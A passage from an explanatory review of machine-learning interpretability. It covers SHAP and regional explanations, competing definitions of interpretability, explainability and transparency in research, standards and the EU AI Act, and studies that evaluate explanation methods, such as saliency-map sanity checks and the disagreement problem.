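Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the SHAP values, which makes the features independent. They proved that if the average size of a feature's SHAP values is then at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature comes close to the model. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, the average squared difference between the two is less than d² × ε. A similar guarantee, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the approximation most people use.

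The guarantee is an advance, but a weak one for models with many features. With ten features and an average size of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative when outputs lie between 0 and 1. Shuffling also creates impossible cases, so a feature can get a high score only because the model uses it for people who don't exist. The method therefore protects against discarding a feature that matters, but may keep one that doesn't. It also doesn't restore the lost information about when a feature matters. In the product model, the two inputs are already independent, so their average size is still 1/4.

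### Explaining one region at a time

A regional explanation describes a model's behaviour over part of the input space. *VINE* (2019), an early proposal, treated regional explanations as exceptions to a global description. It argued that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading LIME explanations for 10 random records out of 100,000.

The partial dependence curve is a common global description. To draw it, researchers vary one feature for every case, record how each prediction changes, and average the curves. In the product model, varying x1 from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 1 if x2 is 1, and leaves it at 0 if x2 is 0. The average rises from 0 to 1/2, although no individual prediction does.

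Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, found the same problem in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The hour of day affects predictions differently on working and non-working days, but the average curve doesn't show this. Their method uses a decision tree to split the cases into regions where the individual curves are as alike as possible, and draws one curve for each region.

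*Effector* (2024), a software package, measures how much variation between cases each average curve hides and how much of the variance in the model's predictions an explanation reproduces. In the product model, the average curves for x1 and x2 together reproduce two thirds of the variance. Splitting the cases by x2 recovers the rest, because the prediction equals x1 when x2 is 1 and is always 0 when x2 is 0.

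Dividing cases into regions can also reconcile attribution methods that otherwise conflict. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions where two such methods agree. In one example, the model contains the term 3 × x1 × x2, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that measures x1 on its own gives x1 zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel, while a method that counts the interaction in full gives it 3 × x1 × x2. Once the cases are split by the value of x2, both methods give 3 × x1 where x2 is 1 and −3 × x1 where x2 is −1.

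Amoukou and Brunel instead form regions by estimating, for each case, how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. They group cases with similar results and give every case the averages for its group. On the six-input model this identified 97% of the relevant features. On a harder model with products of inputs it identified 67%, compared with 44% for both SHAP and LIME. They also describe a case where their grouping fails. If a model returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, leaving out a feature causes the same squared error in both regions, so the method can't separate them unless it also records the direction of the error.

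Regional explanations help when a few simple conditions determine how the features interact, as in these examples, but not much otherwise. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no inputs and returns 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". Changing x1 always changes the prediction, but the direction depends on all nine other inputs. A tree that splits on one input at a time would need 512 regions before x1 had a constant effect in each, and a person would learn more from the model's one-sentence definition.

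### Methods, questions or needs?

The distinction is a poor way to sort methods. SHAP produces numbers for one prediction, and researchers average these numbers over many predictions to describe a whole model. One path through a decision tree is a local explanation, and the whole tree is a global one. In a linear model, Lipton noted, the weights describe relationships that hold globally, so the slope is the same at every input.

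The distinction between local and global explanations matches users' needs only loosely. A local explanation can be the first sign of a general fault, although Doshi-Velez and Kim linked bias detection with global understanding. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME's explanation of a single post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". They then found that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

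A rejected borrower who suspects discrimination needs to know how the lender treated similar applicants, as well as why it rejected her.

The distinction between local and global works best for questions. "Why did this borrower get this score?" is a local question, "What generally raises a borrower's score?" is a global one, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that features can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse. They also wrote that a globally faithful explanation would be locally faithful, but this is certain only if the explanation is faithful everywhere. A surrogate model that agrees with a black box on 90% of patients could still disagree with it on every patient with asthma.

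Even for questions, the distinction fails when a rule holds exactly on part of the input space. In the product model, the prediction is 0 whenever x2 is 0, whatever x1 is. This rule completely explains the prediction at (1, 0), so it is local by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, but it is also a general pattern that covers half of all inputs. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) makes the distinction even less clear with an algorithm whose local explanations are all consistent with one decision tree that approximates the whole model, even if that tree is too large to construct in full. By contrast, local explanations generated independently may be inconsistent for two similar cases, according to *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020).

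Stating which inputs an explanation covers and how often it is right about them is more informative than calling it local or global. The rule about x2 covers two of the four inputs and is always right. "The prediction is 0" covers all four and is right about three. The refusal condition in Rudin's loan example is also right for every client it covers, and a client who doubted the bank could look for someone who met the condition and still got a loan.

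## Are the three words names for one property or for several?

People who work with explanation methods disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists in natural language processing, 10 from companies and 5 from universities, to define both words. Seven said the words were interchangeable, and the others drew a distinction.

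Their definitions were less divided than that suggests. Ten of the 15 said explainability concerns a model's output, whatever happens inside the model, and ten said interpretability concerns the inner workings. So at least two people called the words interchangeable and still linked explainability to the output. The industry specialists used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get these interviews, and they warn against generalizing from the percentages.

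### Synonyms, opposites and swapped definitions

Some researchers deliberately use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation and equates the two terms. For Miller, an explanation answers a why-question, and people who ask one usually have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" may want to know why it didn't label it "beetle", and then "the animal has eight legs" is a good answer.

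Authors who distinguish the words often do so by the question each one answers, but they disagree about which word goes with which question. The white paper *Transparent AI* pairs interpretability with "how" and explainability with "why". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision-making, pairs explainability with "how" and defines it as understanding the internal procedures behind an output. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed would call that interpretability.

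The difference between "how" and "why" is also a weak basis for distinguishing the words, because Miller counts both as questions that an explanation can answer. With the pneumonia card, the two questions often have the same answer. Whether a doctor asks how or why a patient got a score of 4, the answer is 3 + 2 − 1.

Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability and think a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that interpretable models are not always explainable. Other authors use the words interchangeably.

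Zhong describes Gilpin and colleagues' position as a reversal of the view that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, but both positions imply that every explainable model is interpretable. They disagree only about whether every interpretable model explains its outputs. The answer depends on what needs explaining. The pneumonia card, for example, explains its scores completely but doesn't explain why patients with asthma died less often.

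### Two definitions from 2026

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review by Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, distinguishes interpretability from explainability. It calls a model interpretable if people can follow or approximate its inner workings, and explainable if they can also connect those workings to what scientists know about the field.

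Their examples include the formulas that astronomers use for the density of dark matter around galaxies. The formulas are interpretable because astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve, but not fully explainable because they don't know why the curve has that shape. By this standard, the asthma line on the pneumonia card was interpretable from the start and became explainable when somebody connected it with intensive care.

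This distinction separates reading a number from knowing why the data produced it, but the boundary is blurred. Gambhir and colleagues say that interpretability has nothing to do with knowledge of the field, yet they call Newton's law of gravity interpretable partly because people can read its constant as the strength of gravity, which requires knowledge of physics.

Zhong separates the words by activity. Analysts interpret a model when they make sense of it, and explain it when they give somebody else an account of it. Interpretability is therefore the degree to which an observer can gain a meaningful understanding of something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. A doctor interprets the card and explains the score to a patient, who must then interpret the explanation.

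The two accounts can classify the same model differently. An astronomer can explain to a student how the density formula produced a particular value, so the result is explainable in Zhong's sense, even though nobody can explain the formula's shape. Zhong also concedes that these definitions depend on the observer and are not measurement scales.

### How "explainable AI" spread

The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" appeared in 2004 in a paper on a training game for the US Army. It became a common name for the field after the US military research agency DARPA announced a programme called Explainable AI, or XAI, in 2016. The programme, which funded research teams until 2021, aimed for models that people could understand and appropriately trust, with little loss of accuracy.

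Some of DARPA's Explainable AI teams modified neural networks to learn features people could put into words, some built models with a more interpretable structure, and some inferred an understandable model from a black box's behaviour. "Explainable AI" therefore covered both of Lipton's categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. This helps explain why many later authors treat interpretability as one part of explainable AI, while others, including Rudin, contrast the two.

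The programme also helped popularize the idea that more accurate models are less explainable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, cite Gunning, who managed the programme, as a source of this view. They argue that accurate, complicated models are hard to understand but no harder to explain than simpler ones.

### Does complexity make a model less explainable?

Erasmus and colleagues start from four theories of explanation in the philosophy of science. In each, an explanation has three parts: the thing to be explained, the facts that explain it, and a process that connects them. In the oldest, the process is a logical deduction from facts that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract steel and somebody has brought a magnet near it.

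A physicist could add the friction of the table, the distance to the magnet and the laws of motion to the explanation. This would make it harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow from the facts. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more complicated never makes the thing it explains less explainable, and they argue that the same holds for explanations based on statistics, causes or mechanisms.

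They then apply the theories to an 18-layer neural network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In a clinic, it agreed with experts about 90% of the time across four categories. A deductive explanation of one result would list the numbers that make up the image, every weight in the network, and the rule that the most probable category becomes the output, from which the category follows by arithmetic. To explain why the network is usually right, researchers could cite its training procedure and data. They could also give a causal explanation by describing how signals pass from layer to layer.

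Few doctors would understand the list of weights. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, because they separate explanation from understanding. In their view, to understand something a person needs an explanation and must also grasp it, which depends on the person's knowledge and abilities. The same explanation may be clear to the engineer who built a network and useless to a radiologist. Complexity can therefore stop people from understanding an explanation without making it any less of an explanation.

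This argument is sound if "explainable" means only that an explanation exists. But the word then applies to both the pneumonia card and a network with millions of weights, so it no longer helps to choose between them. Erasmus and colleagues accept that consequence, and say there was never a problem in explaining neural networks. On their account, a hospital that asks its supplier for an explainable model would be asking for something every supplier can already provide. The hospital needs an explanation its doctors can understand.

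### Turning one explanation into another

Interpretation, in this theory, is something people do to an explanation to produce another one that is easier to understand. Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation. Erasmus and colleagues divide interpretations in three ways:

- A total interpretation changes every part of the original explanation, including the description of what it explains. A partial one explains the same thing with different facts or different steps.
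- A local interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original covered. A global one covers them all.
- An approximative interpretation replaces the model with one that gives similar outputs. An isomorphic one replaces it with an equivalent model in a more familiar form.

One of their examples of a total interpretation starts with an explanation that refers to a variable, *v*. If researchers find out that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on a mammogram, they can replace the letter throughout, including in the statement that *v* matters to the classification. One of their examples of a partial interpretation starts with a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Replacing it with a shorter proof from the same premises would be a partial interpretation because only the steps would change.

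The hospital's 11-parameter network can illustrate all six kinds. The original explanation is the network's arithmetic, which gives a score and a decision for each of the eight possible patients.

| Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|
| Total | If the inputs have code names, replace them everywhere with "age 65 or over", "low blood pressure" and "asthma" |
| Partial | Explain why the 72-year-old gets a bed by age and blood pressure instead of by units A and B |
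| Local | For patients aged 65 or over without asthma, the score is 5, plus 4 for low blood pressure |
| Global | Give a rule for all eight patients |
| Approximative | Use the pneumonia card's scores in place of the network's |
| Isomorphic | List the eight patients with their exact scores |

An interpretation can be of more than one kind. LIME, for example, is both local and approximative. Erasmus and colleagues describe SHAP the same way, but that is less accurate because SHAP's averages draw on the whole dataset.

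They define "local" by comparing two explanations. Suppose a network returns the absolute value of any number. The function |*x*| explains all of its outputs, and the simpler function *x* explains its outputs for positive numbers. The second explanation is local relative to the first because it covers a subset of the same outputs. This definition clears up some of the confusion over the word, since a rule can be local relative to a whole model and global relative to one patient's case.

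People may understand one model better than an equivalent one, just as someone may understand an English sentence but not its translation, so an isomorphic interpretation can help. But Erasmus and colleagues note that when researchers copy a useful neural network into a decision tree, an accurate copy tends to be very large. A smaller tree is easier to read but less accurate. As the copy approaches the network's accuracy, its only remaining advantage is whatever people gain from the tree form itself.

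A developer can't use the theory to determine which of two explanations is easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues leave that question to the social sciences, and say that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding what makes an explanation understandable.

### Must an explanation help somebody understand?

Some philosophers hold a pragmatic view of explanation, in which an explanation has to suit its audience. They could object that a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a radiologist, and that Erasmus and colleagues have therefore not shown that neural networks are explainable.

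Erasmus and colleagues reply that they can take the audience into account by choosing whichever theory of explanation suits the purpose. They add that pragmatists accept the same three-part structure with extra conditions, so pragmatists could adapt the theory of interpretation to their own view. Their most important reply is that explanation differs from understanding, and complexity can prevent understanding without removing the explanation. Philosophers widely agree that understanding a thing requires an explanation of it, but a person can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do when they are taught something correctly.

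The student example is convincing, but it doesn't refute the pragmatists. They define an explanation partly by its audience, so they don't need to infer their view from the claim that understanding requires explanation. A pragmatist could say that the student has a text which will become an explanation once the student has learned enough to use it. The two sides would then disagree only about what the word "explanation" means.

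Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, criticize the theory for departing from how people talk. They call its distinction between the two words "rather stipulative", and point out that computer scientists would not work so hard on explainability if it were trivial. They also say that researchers who want to make a model interpretable want to understand the model and its behaviour, and don't usually have an explanation that they want to interpret.

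Erasmus and colleagues could answer that anyone with the weights already has an explanation, but this would persuade only people who accept their theory. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as synonyms and define them in terms of understanding, which may include more than answers to why-questions. Their proposal fits the views of the seven interviewees who called the words interchangeable. Erasmus and colleagues' theory is better at locating a failure, since it distinguishes a hospital that has no explanation of its model from one whose doctors can't follow the explanation they have.

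### Understanding a model and having access to it

Having an explanation also requires access. The weights of a secret model may explain its outputs, but only the owner has them. Lipton's sense of "transparency", which is understanding how a model works, is therefore different from disclosure.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret. People may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the algorithm may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even experts with full access can't follow it.

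Secrecy and complexity are also the two reasons Rudin gives for calling a model a black box. Lack of skill needs a different remedy, because a patient who doesn't know what a negative score means needs someone to explain the pneumonia card, even if the hospital has published it.

Burrell classified the reasons why people lack knowledge of a system. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel classified what they might know about it:

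- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. For the card, this means knowing that it adds points for three facts.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware.

A hospital could have the first two and lack the third. Suppose a fault on one computer makes the hospital's software read a blank blood pressure field as low blood pressure. A doctor who knows the card by heart and a programmer who has read the code could both fail to explain why a patient with normal blood pressure got 2 extra points.

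Creel's types and Lipton's levels overlap only in part. Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trained a model, whereas Creel's functional transparency concerns what the finished system does. Lipton's simulatability is closer to an older idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who, according to Beisbart and Räz, called computer simulations opaque when they involve too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time.

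Some authors make access part of interpretability itself. Gambhir and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple its mechanism. They therefore place proprietary models at the bottom of their scale, below deep neural networks with published weights. Publishing a simple proprietary model would move it from the bottom of the scale to near the top without changing the model.

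### Interpretable but not transparent

A lender may want to explain each refusal and still keep its model secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Chudi Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method for doing both. Without such protection, a competitor can submit many invented applications, record the answers and train a copy of the model. Explanations make this easier, because each one may show how the model treats a whole group of applicants.

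Their method works for models made of if-then rules. Each rule is a set of conditions, and an applicant who meets any one rule is refused. They call an explanation faithful if it contains all the conditions of a rule that the applicant meets, even if it also contains other conditions that are true of the applicant.

In their example, a model refuses everyone with an income under 5K. For a 19-year-old applicant with such an income, "income under 5K and age 20 or under" counts as a faithful explanation, because the model will refuse everyone who fits it. But the explanation hides the fact that the model also refuses older people with the same income.

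An explanation can be faithful but incomplete in another way. If the model also has a rule against unemployed applicants, and this applicant is unemployed, the lender needs to give only one of the two reasons. Zhong and colleagues say the lender should add a notice that there may be other reasons.

Their software chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people as possible, up to a maximum length. They tested it on three credit datasets against simulated competitors who could each submit up to 2,000 applications. On two, competitors who received these explanations generally built worse copies than those who saw the model's actual rules. In some cases, the explanations helped competitors hardly more than no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset.

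They also checked how often explanations were wrong about other applicants. Their own explanations never covered anyone the model had approved. LIME's explanations, used as rules for refusal, wrongly covered 3% to 20% of approved applicants, depending on the dataset.

The extra conditions can still mislead people. The 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that a loan will be available at 21, and then be refused again for the same income. The explanation also makes the lender appear to use age when it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues defend the definition by pointing out that the lender could have split its rule into two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for older people, without changing any decision. The explanation would then quote one of the model's rules exactly. But by the same argument, a lender could add "born in March". The argument assumes that two models are the same if they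 make the same decisions, although Rudin's case against explaining black boxes depends on the difference between matching a model's predictions and matching its calculation.

The paper's title sounds contradictory only if "transparent" has Lipton's meaning. The lender's staff can read every rule, so the model is transparent to them in that sense. Zhong and colleagues use "not transparent" to mean that outsiders can't see the model or easily copy it. The model is still a black box to applicants under Rudin's 2018 definition, because it is secret.

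### Definitions in standards and law

Official bodies define the words differently. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC defined all three in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a technical report on testing AI systems, and defined explainability and transparency again in ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a standard on AI terminology. The US standards agency NIST distinguished all three in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

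| Document | Explainability | Interpretability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation ("how") | The meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose ("why") | Information about the system is available to the people who interact with it |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand ("why") | | Appropriate information about the system is available to the people concerned |
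| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Understanding how the system reached a given result | Understanding how the underlying technology works | Access to the algorithm and data |

All three documents use "transparency" to mean disclosure, but they conflict on the other two words. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanism by which a system works, which the testing report calls "interpretability". NIST uses "interpretability" for why a system produced a result, which ISO/IEC 22989 calls "explainability". A supplier who promised an "explainable" model could therefore meet one definition by describing the mechanism and another by listing the factors behind each result.

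NIST had taken a different approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). One principle required systems to provide evidence or reasons for their outputs. Others required these explanations to be understandable to the people concerned and to reflect accurately how the system works. An explanation could therefore be incomprehensible or wrong and still count as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues also separate explanation from understanding, but they would not accept a false account as an explanation.

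The EU's AI Act doesn't include "interpretability" or "explainability" in its list of definitions. Its preamble describes transparency as including traceability and explainability, so it makes explainability a part of transparency, where NIST treats them as distinct. Two articles matter most:

- Article 13 says that high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.
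- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the role of the system in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 doesn't exactly fit either sense of transparency. It requires enough information for users to interpret the output, which they may be able to do without following the model's calculation. Article 86 depends even less on how the model works, because a lender could explain what part a score played in a refusal without describing how the software calculated it. Zhong notes that European rules on AI and data protection don't require the same kind of explanation for every output.

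Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The European Parliament adopted the amending law in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

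The Commission's proposal did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation already applies unless the final law moved that article's date. The right may have little effect for now, because the proposal did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

US credit law gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance regulator, who said in 2022 that companies keep this duty even if they use an algorithm they don't understand. They conclude that a lawful explanation must be completely faithful, and offer their method as a way to provide one. But a lender that tells the 19-year-old "income under 5K and age 20 or under" has included age in the reason, though its model doesn't use it. The applicant could reasonably argue that this is not the specific reason for the refusal or, in Europe,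 that age was not one of the "main elements" of the decision.

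## How did the missing definition hold back evaluation?

If researchers don't agree on what makes a model interpretable, they can't agree on how to test whether one is. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two approaches that resulted. Some papers showed that a system helped people in a practical application, or a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, and then presented an algorithm for finding the best model in that class.

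Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". That notion gives no way to determine whether all the models in a class are equally interpretable, or whether every application needs the same kind of interpretability. If linear models are simply declared interpretable, then the pneumonia card and a linear model with 1,000 weights are both interpretable, and no experiment could show otherwise.

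Lipton made a similar complaint the same year. Papers claimed interpretability "often axiomatically", he wrote, and sometimes the only proof was an appealing picture.

### A chart without units

DARPA's announcement of its Explainable AI programme included a chart in which more explainable learning methods were less accurate. Rudin objected that the chart had no data behind it and no scale on either axis. It was also unclear which algorithms the chart compared. Rudin asked whether it would be fair to compare CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

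Without a scale for explainability, nobody could test the chart's trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model predicted slightly better than a random forest, which seems to contradict that trade-off. But a defender of the chart could reply that the model was less explainable than it looked, and neither side could measure explainability to check.

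DARPA may have meant the chart only as an illustration, but Rudin's counterexample was at least measurable. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin claims only that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict, and one project can't show that they never do.

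### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that researchers match the evaluation to the claim. They distinguished three levels, which the table applies to the pneumonia card.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task, or part of it | Doctors decide whom to admit, with and without the card |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers use the card to predict scores for invented patients |
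| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Software counts the lines on the card |

Application-grounded tests provide the strongest evidence because they measure how well the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people, to see which better help others do the same task. Such experiments take a lot of time and effort.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper and can address more general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three designs. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say how the input would have to differ to change it.

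Forward simulation can give misleading results. If a model is usually right, people can predict its output by guessing the correct answer, without using the explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) dealt with this by balancing the test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

Functionally-grounded tests use a measurable property, or proxy, instead of people's judgement. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these tests were most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the proxy works. They added that the tests may also suit immature methods or cases where human experiments would be unethical. For example, counting lines on the card is informative only if someone has already found that doctors understand shorter cards better.

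They considered the links between the levels of evaluation an open problem. Researchers didn't know which proxies suited which real applications, what a simplified task had to retain from the real one, or what to consider when choosing a proxy for explanation quality. For example, rule length is a common proxy, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found no evidence that people considered shorter rules more plausible.

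Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Software could then look for hidden factors behind the results, such as time pressure or the user's expertise, and predict which method would suit a new task. They admitted this would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. Twenty tasks and twenty methods would require 400 experiments.

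### How papers tested their methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing, while 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the subject, so only about 5% of all the papers reached Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded level.

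Evaluation had improved, however. One earlier survey found that only 5% of papers quantified how well their method worked, and another found that 21% of 190 papers published up to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues found higher figures but cautioned that the difference might be partly due to the conferences they chose. Among the papers they reviewed, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

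The value of a quantitative test depends on which property it measures. Nauta and colleagues distinguished twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (agreement with the model) and coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe). Of the papers they reviewed that included quantitative tests, 73 measured only one property, often coherence.

Coherence can penalize a correct explanation. A method that correctly reported the minus sign for asthma on the pneumonia card would score badly on coherence, because doctors would find the minus sign implausible. An explanation may look wrong because of a fault in the method or in the model, and readers can't tell which from the explanation alone.

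Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, provide more recent figures in *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should put the foundations of explainability ahead of new methods. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. When they answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model on 88%.

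Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, and 11% formally defined their goal. More than half (56%) claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The drop from 22% doesn't show that user studies have become rarer, because Nauta and colleagues covered more conferences and counted only papers that introduced a method. In both surveys, though, most researchers who tested an explanation did so without people.

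### Randomizing the network

Researchers had long judged saliency maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this could be badly misleading. They reasoned that a map meant to help someone debug a network has to depend on what the network has learned, so they destroyed what it had learned and checked whether the map changed.

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. They then compared the new maps with the originals. For example, a gradient explanation of the card consists of its weights, 3, 2 and −1, so random weights would give a different explanation.

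In the experiments, simple gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. So did maps from GradCAM, which measures how strongly the network's last image-processing layer influences the score. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative influences as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed the test.

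Other methods gave mixed results. For a photograph of a bird, the maps from integrated gradients still showed the bird's outline after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. Numerically, the pattern of positive and negative influences no longer matched the original, but a person looking at the two maps could easily have missed the difference.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and retrained the network. It memorized the random labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing useful about zeros.

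They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in any image without a trained model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output. This helps explain why the maps had seemed convincing, since people expect a bird classifier to look at the bird's outline. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a single photograph. Readers can't see this problem when a paper shows a map only for the correct label.

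The checks can rule out a method for some purposes, but they can't show that it is right. As Nauta and colleagues point out, an explanation that changes when the weights change may still be wrong. Even so, Adebayo and colleagues found a serious fault without defining interpretability, using only one requirement that followed from what the maps were for.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods may explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

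All but one of the data scientists thought that the numbers from different explanation methods were not directly comparable. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those whose effect has the same direction in both.

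Two methods can agree by one measure and disagree by another. In the model that multiplies x1 by x2, the Shapley values at (1, 0) are 1/8 and −3/8, and the gradients are 0 and 1. Both methods rank x2 first, so feature agreement for the top feature is 1. But they disagree on the sign of x2, because its Shapley value is negative and its gradient is positive. Neither method is wrong, because they measure different things.

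Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of data and model. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

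*Position* traces part of this trouble to the missing definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that even feature-based explanations, one very popular type, have no formal gold standard. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents mentioned feature attribution 24 times, across 16 different methods. As reasons for their choice of method, 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research.

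In the same survey, 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but about three quarters said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People who liked these methods may have been more willing to respond, and earlier research found that some data scientists are enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The answers therefore show that practitioners value the methods, but they are weak evidence that the methods work.

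Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers could control how much the methods disagree. This spares users a confusing choice, but explanations that agree can still be misleading. The original versions of LIME and SHAP, for example, both vary features as if they were independent, so their agreement can't reveal an error caused by that assumption.

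### Simulating a model, following it and catching its mistakes

The clearest evidence that "interpretable" combines several testable claims comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance.

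In the first experiment, the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights as well as its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

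The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. The researchers used this apartment to test whether people would notice the error.

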